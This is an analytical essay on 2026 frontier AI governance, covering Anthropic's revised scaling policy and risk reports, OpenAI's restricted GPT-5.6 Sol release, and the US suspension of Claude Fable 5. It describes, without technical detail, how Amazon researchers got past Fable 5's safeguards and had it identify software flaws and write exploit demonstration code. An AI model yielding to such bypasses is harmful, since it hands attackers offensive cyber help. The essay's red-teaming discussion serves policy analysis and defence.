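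The legal document also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This matters for Astra because one scenario OpenAI considered was an intrusion into the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". This would clearly count under the legal document, but might fall well short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm.

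The Code improves on a bare claim of sufficiency because it requires each company to write down its criteria and defend them, but the company chooses them itself. OpenAI describes in detail what puts a model in the top tier, but not how much residual risk it would accept from such a model. The Code therefore requires companies to set something like the British upper limit but doesn't set one itself, and it has no equivalent of the test for gross disproportion.

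### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed that language in its revision of 24 February 2026. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

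Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund trace an escape clause in a footnote, which at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was merely about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

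The revision also turned one of Anthropic's own commitments, a demanding standard for protecting model weights against theft by governments, into a recommendation for the industry. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the changes, mainly because dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after examining its replacement, a set of published safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. They thought it better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise the company would not follow. But they worried that other companies would weaken their policies without adding the same transparency.

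Thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That seems right, because the policy no longer obliges Anthropic to stop even if a risk report reveals that the company considers the risk unacceptable.

The new reports also depend heavily on Anthropic's own judgement. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report. According to thezvi, the trust had not requested one for the August report.

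### Models held back

Anthropic published that report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it, finds that two of the four risks the company assesses had risen, though neither went above "low". These were misalignment in high-stakes settings and help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic reassessed the second risk after discovering the gap in its classifiers.

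The report also disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as calling it one of many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release, so this is not a clear case of a developer refusing to sell a model because it is too dangerous. Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily for its own coding and research. Keeping a model internal prevents customers from misusing it, but the company still has to guard against theft and the model's own mistakes. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

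OpenAI was slowing down that month. Anthropic, however, said its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

By the end of November Anthropic had changed course. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment. Amodei described the delay as a precaution rather than a response to an incident.

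The first justification requires a developer to hold back a model when the second premise fails, meaning the safeguards aren't good enough. Anthropic paused its release voluntarily, nine months after dropping its promise to pause. It can also end the pause whenever it chooses, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it had ended too soon unless they knew how much the filters have to improve.

The pause seems hard to justify by its marginal effect on risk, since rivals continue to sell comparable models and Anthropic's absence removes only its own small share of the risk. Amodei responds that companies influence one another. When new recruits chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he tells them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also wants legislation to govern the pace of development for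 everyone.

The calculation with ten companies leaves this out, because it assumes that the other nine don't react. If one company's withdrawal leads three others to withdraw, the gang's chance of getting help falls from 65 to 47 per cent, rather than to 61. But Amodei's evidence is anecdotal, and companies can also lead each other to take fewer precautions, which is what Williams and Freund feared when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

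## A disputed judgement: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government imposed restrictions that led the company to withdraw the model from all customers. Anthropic and the government were judging the same safeguards and the same reported way around them, but disagreed about whether the model was safe enough to sell.

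### From launch to restoration

Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday 9 June 2026, while Anthropic's Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get an export licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

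Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, objected that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

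In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list. He wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The government cleared the version with fewer safeguards first, which makes sense if it trusted a list of known users more than Anthropic's filters.

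Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained cyber classifier.

### Amazon's report and Anthropic's reply

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud service. By Anthropic's account, the researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic described that code on 30 June, but its 12 June statement had mentioned only minor flaws that were already known.

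Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company tried the same tasks on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable 5.

Many security specialists agreed. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She said the government's response "seems way out of line" with it, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised the letter and explained it in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable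 and Mythos*.

Stamos accepts that Mythos is probably the best model for finding flaws. He argues that it is special because it can search an enormous program for hours and then write complete, working attacks. Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do this. Stamos saw no evidence that Amazon had got anything that other public models couldn't provide, often with no filter to get past. He also thinks Anthropic partly created the problem by presenting Mythos as far beyond every other model.

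The best argument for the government starts from Anthropic's own caution. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that Anthropic had decided the model was too dangerous to release publicly without its safeguards. If people can easily get past those safeguards, the public version poses a foreseeable risk to national security, and governments might well intervene if another technology posed a risk of that size. But Amazon's findings don't show that the safeguards against the most dangerous work were easy to get past.

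Amazon's public comments do little to resolve the dispute. A spokesperson declined to share details of the company's discussions with the government. When Fable 5 returned, *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by the security chief of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, praised the new guardrails for not giving adversaries "significant new security capabilities", but did not say whether the old ones had.

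### What depends on unnamed sources

The most damaging claim against the government is that it had already approved the launch. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report, cites people close to the matter as saying that, days earlier, agencies within the Commerce Department itself had tested and approved Fable 5. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters much the same. Axios' source, also close to the company, made the weaker claim that the government had known about the launch and "did not object".

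On the record, Anthropic says only that it worked with the US government and others to test the safeguards before launch. Officials may have tested the model and raised no objection, and the company may have taken that as approval. No named official has confirmed more than that in these accounts.

Accounts of the final hours also conflict. An Anthropic source said the company got 90 minutes' notice to take the models down and no details of the threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a different version, which David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave under his own name. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Both accounts could be true, since a company that thinks a bypass is harmless may refuse to withdraw a product on short notice.

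Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. If the group had, the government's case would be much stronger, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised the suspicion with the company.

The decision also came during a separate dispute, in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the two were connected. Stamos thought officials might have either overreacted to something they didn't fully understand or punished a company they disliked, and the public evidence can't rule out either explanation.

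The most useful testimony came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler also said that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that no such review was required. The government therefore says it assessed the risks, but the testimony does not establish what the assessment found.

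### Evidence, uplift or standard

The disagreement could have been about whether a bypass existed, whether it gave attackers any uplift, or how much residual risk was acceptable. The public record shows that a bypass existed, since Amazon found one and Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it. In June, Anthropic officials had argued that the finding did not show a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, but the company later described the model doing something its filter was meant to block.

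The evidence on uplift favours Anthropic. If much weaker models can produce the results Amazon obtained, those results gave attackers almost no additional help. Anthropic ran the comparison and had an interest in its outcome, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it because the other models are publicly available.

Anthropic's fix sends requests that the new classifier blocks to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had matched Fable 5 in the comparison. The fix may therefore have made little difference to what an attacker could learn about the flaws in Amazon's report. It would matter more if the same technique could also have unlocked abilities that only Fable 5 has.

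That possibility is the hardest part of the uplift question to settle. Amazon's results are a lower bound on what the technique could do, as a capability test is for a model. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, but outsiders can't tell how hard anyone tried to extend it.

A narrow bypass is also evidence about the rest of the safeguards, but its strength depends on how often researchers would find one even in strong safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the safeguards are seriously weak, and that researchers would find a narrow bypass in weak safeguards within days 99 per cent of the time. If they would find one as quickly in strong safeguards 90 per cent of the time, finding one raises the chance of serious weakness only to about 11 per cent. If that figure is only 30 per cent, the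 chance rises to about 27 per cent. Anthropic was in effect making the first assumption, since it expected people to find narrow jailbreaks even in strong safeguards.

The remaining dispute is over the standard for judging risk. Anthropic argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risk comparable to that of models already on sale, which is a claim about marginal risk. It warned that recalling models over a narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same rule to everyone. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. The government was apparently judging what Fable 5 could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic was judging what this particular failure had let through.

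The public record doesn't show which approach was right, because the government never published a level of risk it would accept. A US official told the Financial Times that fixing the bypass could end the dispute, and the government did lift the controls after Anthropic retrained its classifier. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the case for the suspension must have depended on something other than a general weakness in the original safeguards.

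Anthropic has since proposed a way to make such judgements more consistent. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

Amazon's bypass would score low on the first, if Anthropic's comparison is right. A shared scale would help a company and a government agree on how serious a jailbreak is, but they would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model.

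### OpenAI's restricted release

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that OpenAI did this at the government's request. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that officials approved access customer by customer.

OpenAI's tests had shown that Sol could find flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and produce building blocks for attacks, but Sol did not produce a complete working attack without help. OpenAI placed Sol below its "Critical" threshold and had planned a wide release. OpenAI accepted the delay as a short-term step but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad.

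CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Sol went on general release on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release Sol, but a White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." Taken literally, the official's statement would also mean that no agency could have formally approved Fable 5 in June.

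### Who checks the argument now

Officially, federal review before release is voluntary. On 2 June, a week before Fable 5's launch, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to design, by 1 August, a framework for developers to work with the government before releasing advanced models. Developers could give officials access up to 30 days early and choose trusted partners for early use together with them. The order expressly does not authorize a licensing or preclearance requirement, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes.

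The Fable 5 case makes it harder to call this process purely voluntary. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers have a strong reason to accept a review if declining it risks an export ban.

Anthropic promised in June to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks. The government should then be less likely to learn of a bypass from a competitor or an investor. But these commitments don't necessarily help the public check a safety case. The Center for AI Safety cites reports that, days after the executive order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

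Outside auditors are another possible check. Members of Congress Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have released a draft bill that would require independent audits of the most advanced AI developers, according to the Center for AI Safety.

An auditor could check whether a company's safeguards are running, and might have noticed that Anthropic's biology filters were off for its contractors. An auditor would be less useful in a dispute like the one over Fable 5, where everyone agreed that the bypass existed. Auditors can check a company against a standard, but someone else has to set the standard, and an auditor hired by the company may be reluctant to displease it.

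Embedded evaluators would go further by working inside a company while it builds and tests a model, instead of examining the model shortly before release. Stamos compares this to aviation, where the US regulator has staff at Boeing's headquarters and in its factories. If the regulator grounds a plane, Boeing knows why and what it must fix. Anthropic's promise in June was more modest. It said it would assign its own technical staff to work alongside government evaluators during testing. Permanent evaluators could follow changes to the safeguards after release, but they might also come to share the company's outlook, and they would need written rules as much as the inspectors at Boeing do.

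### Should governments approve access?

The case for government approval is that a developer judging its own safeguards has money at stake and may not know who is trying to misuse its models. A government can also bind every company at once, which matters when each can point to its rivals to show that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

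One argument against the suspension is that withholding a model from the public also withholds it from hospitals and software companies that could use it to protect themselves. The June order cut off allies as well. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Approving customers one at a time also lets officials favour some firms over others, and the existing dispute with the Pentagon made it hard for Anthropic's customers to be sure that this had not happened.

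Export law was poorly suited to suspending Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A customer in another country sends Fable 5 a prompt and receives an answer, but never receives the model. The government could argue that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that this argument is hard to fit to the existing rules. On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

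These objections are strongest against the government's action in June, which relied on a private letter and no published standard. They are weaker against a law that sets out in advance what developers must prove, gives them time to fix problems and applies to their competitors too. Stamos suggests that such rules should target a model's ability to create complete, working attacks, since finding individual flaws has become easy. Under that rule, Amazon's findings alone would probably not have justified suspending Fable 5. But Stamos expects open-weight models to be much more capable than Mythos within a year, and no approval process for American companies could withdraw those.
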